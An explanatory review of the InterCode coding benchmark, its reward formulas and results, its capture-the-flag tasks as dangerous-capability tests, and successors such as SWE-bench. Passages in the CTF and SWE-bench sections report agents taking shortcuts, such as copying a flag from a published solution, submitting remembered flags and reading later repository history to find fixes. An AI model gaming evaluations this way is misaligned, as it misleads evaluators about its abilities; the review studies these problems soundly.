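Bash is the usual command language of a Linux terminal. The original dataset, *NL2Bash* (2018), pairs English descriptions with commands, but many descriptions don't name a file or folder, so the commands had nothing to run on. The InterCode team took 1,000 commands that each combine at least four utilities (small programs such as "find" and "sort") and removed those that wouldn't work in the container. They added missing file names and kept 200 commands. The resulting tasks fall into four groups. Three have their own specially built file systems, the first of which is deliberately harder, and the fourth works on any file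 system.

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. Spider's development set has 1,034 questions about 20 databases, which the team converted to run on MySQL, a common database program. The Python tasks needed almost no changes. The agent can try out code and write its own tests before it submits a function. The reward is the share of MBPP's tests that the function passes. The InterCode paper reports no model results for Python.

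Yang and colleagues checked the Bash and SQL environments by having a dummy agent enter each reference command and confirming that it earned a reward of 1. This check catches commands that crash and rewards that don't work, but not reference commands that answer the wrong question.

### How the Bash reward works

A Bash task may ask for information, for a change to the files, or for both. Many different commands can do the same job, and no program can decide in general whether two Bash commands are equivalent. InterCode therefore runs both the agent's commands and the reference and compares the results:

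R = 0.34 × sim(A, G) + 0.33 × (1 − erf(m)) + 0.33 × c/n

- sim(A, G) is the similarity between the agent's latest output A and the reference output G, from 0 to 1. It uses TF-IDF, the word-weighting method that WebShop's designers used to find product attributes.
- m is the number of file changes that the agent missed or shouldn't have made. The error function erf rises quickly from 0 towards 1, and erf(1) is already 0.84, so a single mistake costs most of this part.
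- n is the number of changes that the agent and the reference have in common, and c is how many of them left the file with the right content. If n is zero, c/n counts as 1.

Suppose the task is to count the Python files in a folder, and the agent answers 5 instead of 4. The outputs have nothing in common, so the first part is 0. But neither the agent nor the reference changed any files, so the other two parts get full marks, and the reward is 0.66.

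An agent can therefore earn two-thirds of the reward on a question like this without doing anything useful. In *StateFlow*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested an agent that solved 36% of the Bash tasks but had an average reward of 0.80. They took the high rewards to mean that it had partly solved many of the others. But their figures imply that its failed attempts averaged about 0.69, hardly more than an agent gets for a wrong answer to a question that involves no file changes, so the success rate is the safer measure.

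### The SQL reward, with a small table

A SQL query returns a list of records, and the reward depends on which records the agent found and in what order:

R = |A ∩ G| / |A ∪ G| × (τ + 1)/2

A is the agent's latest output and G is the reference output. The first factor is the number of records in both, divided by the number in either. The second factor uses only the shared records. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of these records in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for perfect order and −1 for reversed order.

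For an invented example, suppose the question asks for the names and grades of four pupils, highest grade first.

| Position | Reference | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, 12 | Ben, 11 |
| 2 | Ben, 11 | Ana, 12 |
| 3 | Caro, 10 | Caro, 10 |
| 4 | Dev, 9 | Eli, 8 |

The lists share three of their five distinct records (Ana, Ben and Caro), so the first factor is 3/5. These three records form three pairs. Ana and Ben are in the wrong order and the other two pairs are in the right order, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The second factor is therefore (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3. The reward is 3/5 × 2/3 = 0.4, which counts as a failure in the success rate.

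If the agent had returned all four correct records in reverse order, the reward would have been 0. An error message also earns 0, and a record with its columns swapped, such as "12, Ana", doesn't match at all. As printed, the formula penalises records for being out of order even when the question doesn't ask for a particular order. Databases don't guarantee an order unless the query specifies one, so a correct query could in principle fail.

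### The results with ten turns

The main experiment compared two conditions. In "Single Turn", the model wrote one command and InterCode scored its result. In "Try Again", the model had up to ten turns and saw the output and the reward after each.

| Success rate, % | SQL, one attempt | SQL, ten turns | Bash, one attempt | Bash, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1 | 73.7 | 34.0 | 48.5 |
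| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 10.5 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 46.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 7.4 | 15.6 | 24.6 | 38.7 |
| PaLM 2 (text-bison) | 11.5 | 12.9 | 17.0 | 22.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.6 | 6.3 | 16.0 | 24.5 |
| StarChat-16B | 8.9 | 9.7 | 17.7 | 23.7 |

Every model did better with more turns. GPT-4's gain on SQL was by far the largest, and even on the hardest group of questions its success rate rose from 3.0% to 52.4%. On Bash, it solved 97 tasks instead of 68.

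Success rates levelled off in later turns. In the logs, the models often repeated earlier commands or made small edits to a query that needed a different approach. Yang and colleagues suggested that the models had trouble picking out what mattered as the history grew, and that a longer context or better memory might help.

For comparison, the researchers did 15 of the SQL tasks themselves and solved 13, though 15 tasks are too few for a precise human score. Unlike the models, they had to decide when they were finished. They also tended to split a question into several queries, while the models usually tried to answer it with one large query. To find the average weight of the most popular dog breed, for example, a person might first query which breed was most popular and then look up its weight.

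### How much of the SQL gain came from finding the table names?

In the single attempt, the model saw the question but not the database's *schema*, the list of its tables and columns, so it had to guess their names. For example, one database has a table named "highschooler", and a query for "high_schoolers" returns an error. Bash instructions provide more information, since they usually name the relevant folder and often hint at the command.

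With more turns, the model could look up the table and column names. In Try Again, 60.3% of the second actions on SQL included a command that lists the tables or describes their columns. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the schema in the prompt.

| SQL success rate, % | No schema, one attempt | No schema, ten turns | Schema, one attempt | Schema, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
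| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 10.5 | 47.3 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| PaLM 2 (text-bison) | 11.5 | 12.9 | 61.4 | 63.9 |
| PaLM 2 (chat-bison) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 49.2 | 54.9 |

The schema helped GPT-3.5 more than nine extra turns did. With the schema, it answered 67.9% of the questions in one attempt, compared with 47.3% in ten turns without it. The schema also reduced the gain from extra turns from 36.8 points to 4.9. Yang and colleagues write that the models "still benefit greatly" from interaction, which is a generous description of these results. Part of the remaining gain may come from seeing the reward, which Single Turn doesn't provide.

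The InterCode team didn't run GPT-4 with the schema, but other researchers did so on Spider. *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (2023) reports about 74% for GPT-4 in one attempt without examples, and *Retrieval-augmented GPT-3.5-based Text-to-SQL Framework with Sample-aware Prompting and Dynamic Revision Chain* (2023) lists 72.9%. The scoring rules differ, but these figures are close to the 73.7% that GPT-4 reached in ten turns without the schema. Most of GPT-4's improvement from 9.1% probably came from finding information that other tests supply from the start.

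Finding a database's schema takes skill, and not every model had it. Text-bison could write SQL, since it answered 61.4% of the questions when it was given the schema, but it answered only 12.9% when it had ten turns to explore the database instead. People often work with databases they don't know, and a test that always included the schema would not have shown this difference between text-bison and GPT-4.

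### ReAct and Plan-and-Solve on coding tasks

Yang and colleagues also used InterCode to compare prompting strategies for GPT-3.5. These included ReAct, in which the model writes a thought before each command, and Plan-and-Solve, a method by Lei Wang and colleagues in which the model writes a numbered plan and then carries it out.

One SQL question asks for the name of the series on the TV channel that showed the episode "A Love of a Lifetime". With ReAct, the model solved it in seven turns:

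| Turn | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the tables | cartoon, tv_channel, tv_series |
| 2 | Describe tv_series | It has a column for the channel |
| 3 | Find the channel for this episode | 700 |
| 4 | Find the series where channel_number is 700 | Error: no such column |
| 5 | Describe tv_channel | Its columns include id and series_name |
| 6 | Find the series where id is 700 | Sky Radio |
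| 7 | Submit | |

With Try Again, the same model began by querying two tables it had made up, "table1" and "table2". It then listed the real tables and looked at their columns, but kept writing large queries with wrong column names until its ten turns ran out.

Wu and colleagues later reran the strategies with InterCode's own code and a newer version of GPT-3.5. The table shows both sets of results.

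| GPT-3.5, success rate, % | SQL, 2023 | SQL, rerun | Bash, 2023 | Bash, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10.5 | – | 34.5 | – |
| Try Again | 47.3 | 56.4 | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| ReAct | 58.7 | 50.7 | 20.5 | 32.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 49.1 | 47.7 | 28.0 | 23.5 |

In the original SQL test, ReAct scored 11 points higher than Try Again. It also took fewer turns (5.3 versus 7.3), and fewer of its commands failed (7% versus 46%). On Bash, it scored 26 points lower than Try Again.

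Yang and colleagues attributed the contrast to the tasks, arguing that adjusting to what it discovers helps an agent with SQL questions, while Bash instructions suit planning. They also found that the strategies solved different tasks. Of the 76 Bash tasks solved by ReAct, Plan-and-Solve or both, only 21 were solved by both.

But the comparison favored Try Again, which had oracle feedback. It showed the model the reward after every command and stopped as soon as the reward reached 1. With ReAct and Plan-and-Solve, the model saw only the output and had to decide for itself when to stop. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) describes a fairer way to retry on the same Spider questions, in which the model stops when it judges its own query correct.

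Wu and colleagues point out that the reward helps more on Bash, where it can rise as the agent gets closer to a solution. On SQL, the reward is nearly always 0 or 1, so the model learns little from it until the task is over. But ReAct also had the advantage of worked examples in its prompt, which showed how to list and describe tables, while Try Again had no examples.

Wu and colleagues rewrote these examples so that the agent always inspected the tables before its first query. GPT-3.5's success rate with ReAct rose from 50.7% to 57.7%, and its share of failed commands fell from 16% to 4%. GPT-4-Turbo's success rate fell slightly, from 60.2% to 57.9%.

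Their own system, StateFlow, goes further by building the order of work into the scaffold. It always lists the tables first, then moves the model through stages for inspecting them, writing a query, checking the result and handling errors. It reached 63.7% with GPT-3.5 at about a fifth of ReAct's cost, and 69.3% with GPT-4-Turbo. Removing the inspection stage hurt performance most, which again suggests that knowing the schema was the main difficulty.

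ReAct's 2023 lead over Try Again on SQL is fairly impressive, since Try Again had oracle feedback, but the lead disappeared with the newer model. Try Again had the same feedback on Bash, so ReAct's deficit there is weak evidence about whether written reasoning is better than retrying. A comparison with the single attempt is fairer in this respect, and the result is worse for ReAct. GPT-3.5 solved 69 Bash tasks with one command and only 41 with ReAct.

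One possible reason is that InterCode grades the latest output. An agent that gives the right answer and then runs another command to check it may overwrite the correct output. Yang and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't run ReAct without its thoughts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the examples.

### Faults in the Bash tasks

Another explanation for the smaller gain on Bash is that many of the tasks were faulty. Westenfelder and colleagues checked all 224 pairs of instructions and commands in the InterCode-Bash data by hand, slightly more than the 200 used in the experiments. They found that 102 had errors and 11 were duplicates, which left 111 sound pairs. In 67 cases, the reference command didn't do what the instruction asked or didn't run. In 57, the instruction was impossible or too vague, and in 32, the container lacked something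 the command needed. Some tasks had more than one fault. They also fixed a bug in the reset script that had let the agent's file system diverge from the one used for the reference command.

InterCode's comparison of outputs was also too strict. Two commands might both correctly report a folder's size, one as a plain number and the other as "4.0K", but their outputs would share hardly any text. Westenfelder and colleagues tested InterCode's method on 300 pairs of equivalent commands. It recognised only 65% of them, though it almost never accepted a wrong answer. They accepted a similarity of 0.75 as a match, whereas InterCode requires a perfect score, so the original rule probably misses more.

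One failure printed in the InterCode paper seems to be of this kind. The task was to compute a checksum for a set of Python files. By its fourth turn, GPT-3.5 had written the reference command plus a step that removed a stray dash from the end of the output. The checksum appears to be correct, but the episode went on for six more turns and counted as a failure.

Westenfelder and colleagues released a corrected version, InterCode-ALFA, with 300 tasks and a less strict comparison. With one attempt per task, GPT-4 scored 68% and GPT-4o 74%. GPT-4 had scored 34% on the original tasks. Its two scores aren't directly comparable because the new version includes new tasks, but flaws in the original benchmark probably caused many of the earlier failures.

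### Later use of the environments

Researchers still use the original tasks, often to train or study smaller models. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025), on training agents for long tasks, uses 200 of the SQL questions as a test. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla ran three small open models in all three environments, after removing 19 SQL tasks with faulty reference answers. The best, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, solved 71.3% of the SQL tasks with the schema supplied, 51.0% of a larger set of Python tasks and 33.5% of the uncorrected Bash tasks.

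Try Again relies on oracle feedback, and an agent without it has to work out whether it has succeeded. Mammen and colleagues studied this problem by training a simple classifier to predict success from the model's internal activity at the end of each action. For the Qwen model on SQL, the classifier scored a successful attempt above a failed one 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A prediction based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words did so 62% of the time.

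Newer coding tests mostly set larger tasks, such as repairing real software in SWE-bench, and *Spider 2.0* (2024) sets larger database tasks. Coding agents now routinely run code and read the result, but long interactions are still hard for them. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) tested agents on a series of requests, each building on the agent's own earlier work. Agents scored 33 points lower in the fifth round, and 41 points lower in the eighth, than on the same kind of request in isolation.

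The number of turns can also change which agent ranks first. *UserSWE* (2026) tests coding agents in conversations with a user. Among the four leading agents, GPT-6 Astra was last up to the third turn and first by the eighth, when the four had resolved between 76.4% and 81.9% of the tasks.

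## InterCode-CTF: hacking puzzles as a test of dangerous capability

Capture-the-flag puzzles are hard to solve in one attempt because the solver has to investigate before answering. Yang and colleagues included a few in the InterCode paper to show what else their environment could run. Within a year, Google was using the same kind of puzzle to check whether its models could carry out cyberattacks.

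### How the puzzles work

In a capture-the-flag competition (CTF), the organisers hide a short piece of text, the *flag*, in a file, program or server, often one they have deliberately made insecure. Contestants who find the flag submit it for points. Flags often end in random characters, which makes them hard to guess.

A program scores each attempt by comparing the submitted text with the correct flag and giving a reward of 1 or 0. This avoids the kind of output comparison that caused false failures in the Bash tasks. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) adds that the puzzles are self-contained and so easy to run in large numbers. But the program checks only the final text, so an agent gets full marks regardless of how it got the flag.

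### From four tasks to 100

The puzzles come from picoCTF, a competition and practice site for school students. The InterCode paper at first described its collection as a "toy dataset" of four tasks, because the researchers had to prepare each one by hand. The October 2023 version lists 100 tasks in the section on new datasets but still gives four in its list of limitations, which appears to be left over from the earlier version.

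*Language Agents as Hackers*, a follow-up paper from late 2023 by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, describes how the set grew. The team first solved each puzzle on the picoCTF site, then copied its files into InterCode, added any software it needed, and solved it again inside the container. Two of the researchers prepared all 100 tasks in six hours. Each task consists of an instruction, the files and the hidden flag.

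The paper also reports the first full test, in which GPT-4 received a short description of the setting and had ten turns to run Bash or Python code. It solved 40 of the 100 tasks.

| Category | What it involves | Tasks | Solved by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skills | Basic use of files and the command line | 33 | 20 |
| Reverse engineering | Working out what a program does | 27 | 7 |
| Cryptography | Recovering hidden messages | 19 | 4 |
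| Forensics | Finding information in stored data | 15 | 7 |
| Binary exploitation | Finding weaknesses in compiled programs | 4 | 0 |
| Web exploitation | Finding weaknesses in websites | 2 | 2 |

There are only two web tasks because the environment has no browser.

GPT-4 did worst on puzzles that needed specialised knowledge and several steps of investigation. All its successes came within the first four turns. When its first idea failed, it tended to repeat the same commands with small changes until it ran out of turns, as the models had done on the Bash and SQL tasks. Yang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had some knowledge of security but had trouble turning that knowledge into actions. They couldn't get GPT-3.5 or two open models to produce usable commands consistently.

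An example in the InterCode paper already suggested that the prompt mattered a lot. GPT-4 had to find a file in a copy of a disk. It succeeded when the prompt named a suitable set of tools, but without that hint it reasoned incorrectly and failed.

### From a coding demonstration to a safety test

After studying how well agents write code, Yang and colleagues also wanted to know whether an agent could use code to do harm. They presented this follow-up work at a workshop subtitled "Security as Key to AI Safety".

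*Gemini* (2023), Google's December report on its first Gemini models, listed CTF puzzles among its tests for "dangerous capabilities", or abilities that could enable large-scale harm. Google intended these tests as an early warning. The strongest Gemini models solved various entry-level puzzles, but all of them struggled with puzzles that needed longer exploration and planning.

In March 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a fuller set of tests, including InterCode-CTF, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* describes the results as poor, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra only slightly ahead of the open model Lemur-70B-Chat.

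People usually quote a figure of 29% from these tests. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, give the count as 24 of 81 tasks. They also list the tasks DeepMind left out: twelve that needed unavailable internet resources, two that needed the model to see images, one whose website had changed, and seven for which they give no reason. Excluding those 22 from the original 100 should leave 78 tasks, not 81, so either the list or the total must be slightly wrong.

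Google soon reported higher scores. *Gemma 2*, a summer 2024 report on the company's open models, compares four models on 76 of the InterCode-CTF tasks. It also includes 13 puzzles that Google wrote and 13 challenges based on Hack The Box, a practice site with much harder material.

| Model | InterCode-CTF (76) | Google's own (13) | Hack The Box (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 12 (16%) | 0 | 0 |
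| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 28 (37%) | 3 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34 (45%) | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62 (82%) | 4 | 0 |

Using a smaller set of tasks can't raise the number solved from 24 to 28. If both figures are for the same version of Gemini 1.0, something else must have changed, such as the prompt or the number of attempts. Google warns that these scores aren't comparable with those from other evaluations because it omitted the tasks that needed internet access.

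By mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 74 of the 76 tasks, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Google used InterCode-CTF as the easy level of its cybersecurity tests, a level it compares to the ability of a college student, and now described the benchmark as largely saturated.

According to the same report, if a model does badly on Google's puzzles, the company concludes that the model can't fully automate an attack, even on a poorly defended organisation, but doing well doesn't establish that it can. Low scores therefore matter most for safety, and they are reassuring only if the model had adequate tools and performed as well as it could.

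### The same model at 31% and 95%

In December 2024, sixteen months after the release of InterCode-CTF, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that their agent had solved 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%. They excluded the benchmark's other 15 tasks as unsolvable in their setup.

They began with an agent based on InterCode's "Try Again" strategy. In a single attempt at each task, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 with it (31%), and the older GPT-4 solved 40. The improvements were mostly simple:

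- The original agent saw only its last five commands, with each result cut to 500 characters. The new one saw its full history, with up to 3,500 characters per result.
- The limit of ten turns rose to 30. The logs showed that agents often found a flag too late to submit it.
- GPT-4o's "structured output" feature made the agent write its commands and flags in a valid format.
- The researchers installed software that the models had tried to use.
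- The agent wrote a ReAct thought before each action. Partway through, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, wrote a plan for it.

The final agent also had up to five attempts at each task, with everything reset in between, so unlike a Reflexion agent, it carried no notes from one attempt to the next.

To find out which parts mattered, Turtayev and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

| Version of the agent | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
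|---|---|
| Full agent | 81 |
| Plan written by GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No plan | 78 |
| No added software | 78 |
| Ten seconds per command instead of five minutes | 78 |
| Ten turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| InterCode's original command format | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini for thoughts and actions | 71 |

No single change explains the result. Reversing any one change reduced the number of tasks solved by between two and ten, and the smallest of these differences could be chance, whereas the full agent solved 55 more tasks than GPT-4o had at the start. Repeated attempts don't fully explain the result either. GPT-4o solved 43 tasks using the original agent with ten attempts per task, while the new agent solved 81 with five.

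Turtayev and colleagues consider ReAct their most important improvement. An early version with ten turns reached 83%, and agents that planned without ReAct did worse. But the experiment in the table didn't include a run without the thoughts, so it doesn't show how much they contributed to the final agent.

They also tried Tree of Thoughts, hoping to solve the last few puzzles. At each step, the model proposed five commands, and the scaffold ran each one from the same state, which it restored by resetting the container and repeating all the earlier commands. An evaluator kept the two most promising results. Tree of Thoughts did no better than ReAct with a plan, and giving ReAct more attempts worked better.

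### What a low score measures

Palisade compares its 95% with DeepMind's 29% and the 72% scored by *EnIGMA*, a 2024 agent by Talor Abramovich and colleagues, including Yang and Narasimhan. EnIGMA had special tools for debugging programs and connecting to servers, and Palisade argued that an agent could do better without them.

These percentages come from different sets of tasks. EnIGMA solved 72 of all 100 tasks, while Palisade excluded 15. EnIGMA's score on the remaining 85 is between 67%, if it solved all 15 excluded tasks, and 85%, if it solved none of them. Palisade solved between 9 and 24 more of those 85 tasks than EnIGMA did.

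The comparison with 29% is harder to interpret because both the model and the scaffold differ. Palisade's paper also leaves out the 82% that Google had already reported for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so newer models had evidently achieved much of the improvement without Palisade's methods. Palisade's own baseline is better evidence for its argument, since GPT-4o was able to solve most of these puzzles but failed two-thirds of them with the original agent.

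Researchers call the effort to bring out a model's full ability *elicitation*. A high score on a sound test shows that a model can do the tasks, but a low score shows only that it failed with the prompt, tools and time it was given. Someone else may find a better setup after the model's release. Turtayev and colleagues cite a similar case from Project Zero, a security team at Google. The team redesigned the agent and raised its score on one group of tasks in a Meta test from 5% to 100%.

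A developer looking for improvements has no obvious point at which to stop, because it can report what it tried but can't prove that nothing else would have worked. Palisade's changes took only weeks, though, and several came from reading the logs and noticing that an agent had lacked a program or run out of turns. A test that skips this step is weak evidence of the model's limits.

### Broken tasks and remembered flags

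Yang and colleagues solved every task inside the container in 2023, but some tasks depended on websites they didn't control. By late 2024, Palisade couldn't use twelve tasks because their online resources were unavailable, and the flag for another no longer matched its website. One task had a flag in the wrong format, which Palisade corrected, and two tasks were identical.

These faults distort the early results. GPT-4 originally solved 40 of 100 tasks, and in Palisade's rerun it solved 40 of 85, or 47%. The category scores are even less reliable. Palisade excluded three of the four binary exploitation tasks, a category where GPT-4 had scored zero, so its own 100% success rate there is based on a single task. Its paper also reports 91% for forensics, although 10 out of 12 is 83%.

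Another problem is that picoCTF is public and popular, so the solutions may have been in a model's training data. Turtayev and colleagues suspected this when an agent based on GPT-3.5 got stuck and submitted flags belonging to other tasks. In another case, an agent used a web address from a different puzzle and found that puzzle's flag.

They tested this by asking the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks. It got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which the researchers saw as a sign that the tasks were easy. Leaving out all nine would hardly change Palisade's result, since the agent would still have solved at least 72 of 76, or 95%. But the test wouldn't detect whether a model remembered how to solve a puzzle without remembering the flag. Turtayev and colleagues thought part of the dataset was probably in the training data of OpenAI's models, and that this might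 help explain those models' lead over Gemini. They still believed most of the improvement from their agent was genuine.

### What repeated attempts do to a score

Many of the later results count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. If an agent has a probability p of solving a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

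1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In the tests that included InterCode-CTF, Google allowed Gemini 2.5 between 5 and 30 attempts per challenge, depending on the challenge's complexity. An agent that succeeds one time in five has a 67% chance of solving a task within five attempts and a 99.9% chance within 30.

This is a reasonable way to look for the upper limit of what a model can do, because an attacker could also try many times. It is a much weaker measure of reliability, which matters because a failed attack on a real system, unlike a failed attempt at a puzzle, may alert its defenders. Scores with different values of k also aren't directly comparable, which is another reason for caution about the 29%, 72% and 95% figures.

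### How did the agent get the flag?

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026), Milner, Shao and colleagues examined the weakness of simple scoring. They ran six models on 240 challenges from four collections, including InterCode-CTF, and checked the full log of each attempt to see where the flag first appeared and whether the agent had carried out an attack before that point. Two language models labelled the logs. Security researchers who checked a sample of 92 agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that no attack had taken place.

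The agents recovered 1,056 flags. An observed attack came before 72.9% of them. In another 10.9%, the agent had worked out the flag in its reasoning, and people confirmed that the reasoning was sound. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. Most of these were exposed somewhere the agent could read them, and only 17 came from memory or an outside source.

In one InterCode-CTF task, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine, but it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag. In a task from another collection, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, so it found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag. Both attempts would normally count as successes.

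| Collection | Flags recovered, median of six models | Recovered flags with an observed attack, median |
|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% |
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

Counting only flags with an observed attack lowered the average score on InterCode-CTF by about 30 percentage points, more than on any other collection. It also changed the models' ranking, to a degree that varied by collection.

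For InterCode-CTF, the drop probably overstates the problem. A third of its tasks test general skills, and some of those require no attack. One asks the agent to find the flag in a file without running the file, and a text search is a legitimate solution. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on very easy challenges even a human reviewer can't always tell a solution from a shortcut. An agent that found an exposed flag hasn't necessarily cheated, but their result is a good reason to read the logs before treating a captured flag as evidence of hacking ability.

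The 79% is also a small example of the elicitation problem. The six models were far stronger than GPT-4o but scored below Palisade's 95% from 2024. They had roughly one attempt per task and a $3 spending limit, and at least one task relied on a download that no longer worked.

### Harder puzzles

Palisade recommended moving to harder collections, which others had already begun to build. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from professional competitions. Developers now use it much as Google used InterCode-CTF. In January 2026, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* reported that Amazon's new model had improved on its predecessor by 7.5%, mainly on the easier Cybench tasks.

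Recent competitions allow comparison with human teams and leave less time for solutions to reach the training data. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025) describes how GPT-5 solved ten challenges from three leading events. The model took 35 minutes to solve a cryptography challenge that 32 of 368 human teams had solved, and 20 minutes to solve another challenge that 36 teams had solved. Agents may score much lower on new puzzles. Milner and colleagues cite a study in which agents scored 14.4% on a reused collection and 6.3% in live competitions, although the live challenges may also have been harder.

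The August 2026 results give a rough idea of how capable strong models are. The median model recovered 87% of the flags on Hack The Box challenges, where Google's models had scored zero in 2024. The two sets of challenges may differ, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large change. The median on Cybench was only 36%, which is best read as a minimum because the same setup allowed few attempts and a small budget. The six models also didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest players in the late-2026 text-game results.

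## What later benchmarks and capability evaluations took over

InterCode made coding tests interactive, but the problems stayed small. In June 2023, the month InterCode came out, John Yang and Carlos Jimenez, both Princeton students, sketched a harder test on a whiteboard. It became SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software. Yang describes this in Snorkel AI's interview *Benchtalks #2* (2026), where he traces his work from InterCode to SWE-bench to ProgramBench, a 2026 benchmark.

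Many later benchmarks resemble the Princeton systems. There is evidence that some are directly connected to them, such as shared authors, shared data or a stated motive, but other groups may have had the same idea independently.

### SWE-bench: real bug reports

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which Yao and Narasimhan co-wrote, took its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Users report bugs and ask for features in posts called *issues*, and programmers propose changes to the code in *pull requests*. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

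The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a list of changes to the code. It doesn't see the tests. The patch succeeds if the failing tests now pass and the tests of existing features (a median of 51 per task) still pass. The projects' own programmers had already written these tests, whereas the researchers had to design reward functions for WebShop and InterCode. Yang explained to Snorkel AI that OpenAI had people write the tests for HumanEval, and the Princeton students didn't have that kind of money.

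In one task, the model had to fix Sphinx, a documentation generator, which formatted a heading wrongly when a certain setting was on. The model found the right function but rewrote it as if the setting were always on, so its code failed a test with the setting off.

The average project has 438,000 lines of code, too many to fit in a model's input in 2023. The first experiments therefore used BM25, which WebShop had also used for search, to pick out files that shared words with the issue. The model then wrote its patch in one go, without working as an agent. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues, or 45. At one input limit, the search missed every relevant file in nearly half of the tasks. But Claude 2 resolved only 4.8% even when it got exactly the files that the real fix had changed, so finding the files was only part of the difficulty.

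SWE-bench kept InterCode's practice of checking answers by running code, but at first left out the interaction. It also left out Docker, the container software that had made InterCode easy to reproduce. Yang recalls rejecting Jimenez's suggestion to use Docker because he thought it was too heavy, which he now calls his mistake.

### SWE-agent: an interface designed for the model

The interaction returned the next year. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, built an agent on ReAct's loop of thoughts, actions and observations. Their own contribution was the set of commands. Human programmers use editors designed for people, and Yang and colleagues argued that models need an "agent-computer interface" designed for them:

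- A search returns at most 50 results. If there are more, the agent gets a request to narrow its search.
- The file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, with line numbers.
- The edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. It rejects an edit that introduces certain errors, such as invalid syntax.
- The scaffold shortens every observation except the last five to a single line.

"SWE-agent: Agent-Computer Interfaces Enable Automated Software Engineering" compared SWE-agent with a "shell-only" agent, adapted from InterCode, that had only an ordinary Linux terminal. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 simpler tasks.

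| | Issues resolved | Average cost of a resolved issue |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with BM25, no interaction | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Shell only, no worked example | 7.33% | $0.79 |
| Shell only | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 18.00% | $1.67 |

Interacting through a plain terminal raised the number of resolved issues from 8 to 33, and the special interface raised it to 54. The paper's introduction reports a gain of 10.7 percentage points from the interface, but that figure compares SWE-agent with the shell agent that had no worked example, and the gain over the shell agent that had one is 7 points. SWE-agent resolved 12.47% of the issues in the full benchmark.

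Further tests removed or changed one part at a time. Without the special edit command, the success rate on the 300 tasks fell to 10.3%, and with whole files in the viewer it fell to 12.7%. With a search tool that showed one match at a time, as ordinary code editors do, the rate was 12.0%, worse than the 15.7% with no search tool. A person would have stopped after a few matches, but the model tended to step through every one until it ran out of budget or filled its context window. None of these tests removed the written thoughts, so they don't show how much the ReAct part contributed.

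### SWE-bench in 2026

Developers soon reported SWE-bench scores with nearly every new model, usually on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI helped select to exclude impossible ones. The best score reached 80.9%. OpenAI then stopped using SWE-bench Verified, and its article *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives the reasons.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks (27.6% of the set), chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 are about 16% of the whole set. A model that solved only the other tasks would score about 84%, so the best models may have had little left to gain. OpenAI also objected that the models' training data had included the solutions. The two problems make each other worse, because a test that accepts only the details of the original fix favours a model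 that has memorised it.

Some agents also found that they could look up the change that fixed a bug, because their copies of the projects included later history. According to Yang, a coding team at Meta's FAIR laboratory revealed this, and other groups had probably missed it in their own logs. SWE-bench's leaderboard, which has accepted more than 300 entries, began requiring full trajectories so that others can check them.

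Yang told Snorkel AI that SWE-bench had been meaningful for about two years. In ProgramBench, his replacement for it, a model must rebuild a whole program from scratch. The 200 programs include the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. The model can run the original but not read its source code, and it can write its version in any language. The tests only run the finished program and compare its behaviour with the original's. Every leading model scored 0% at launch in May 2026. A week later, GPT-5.5 completed one of the easiest tasks, a terminal animation.

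### WebArena: websites that work

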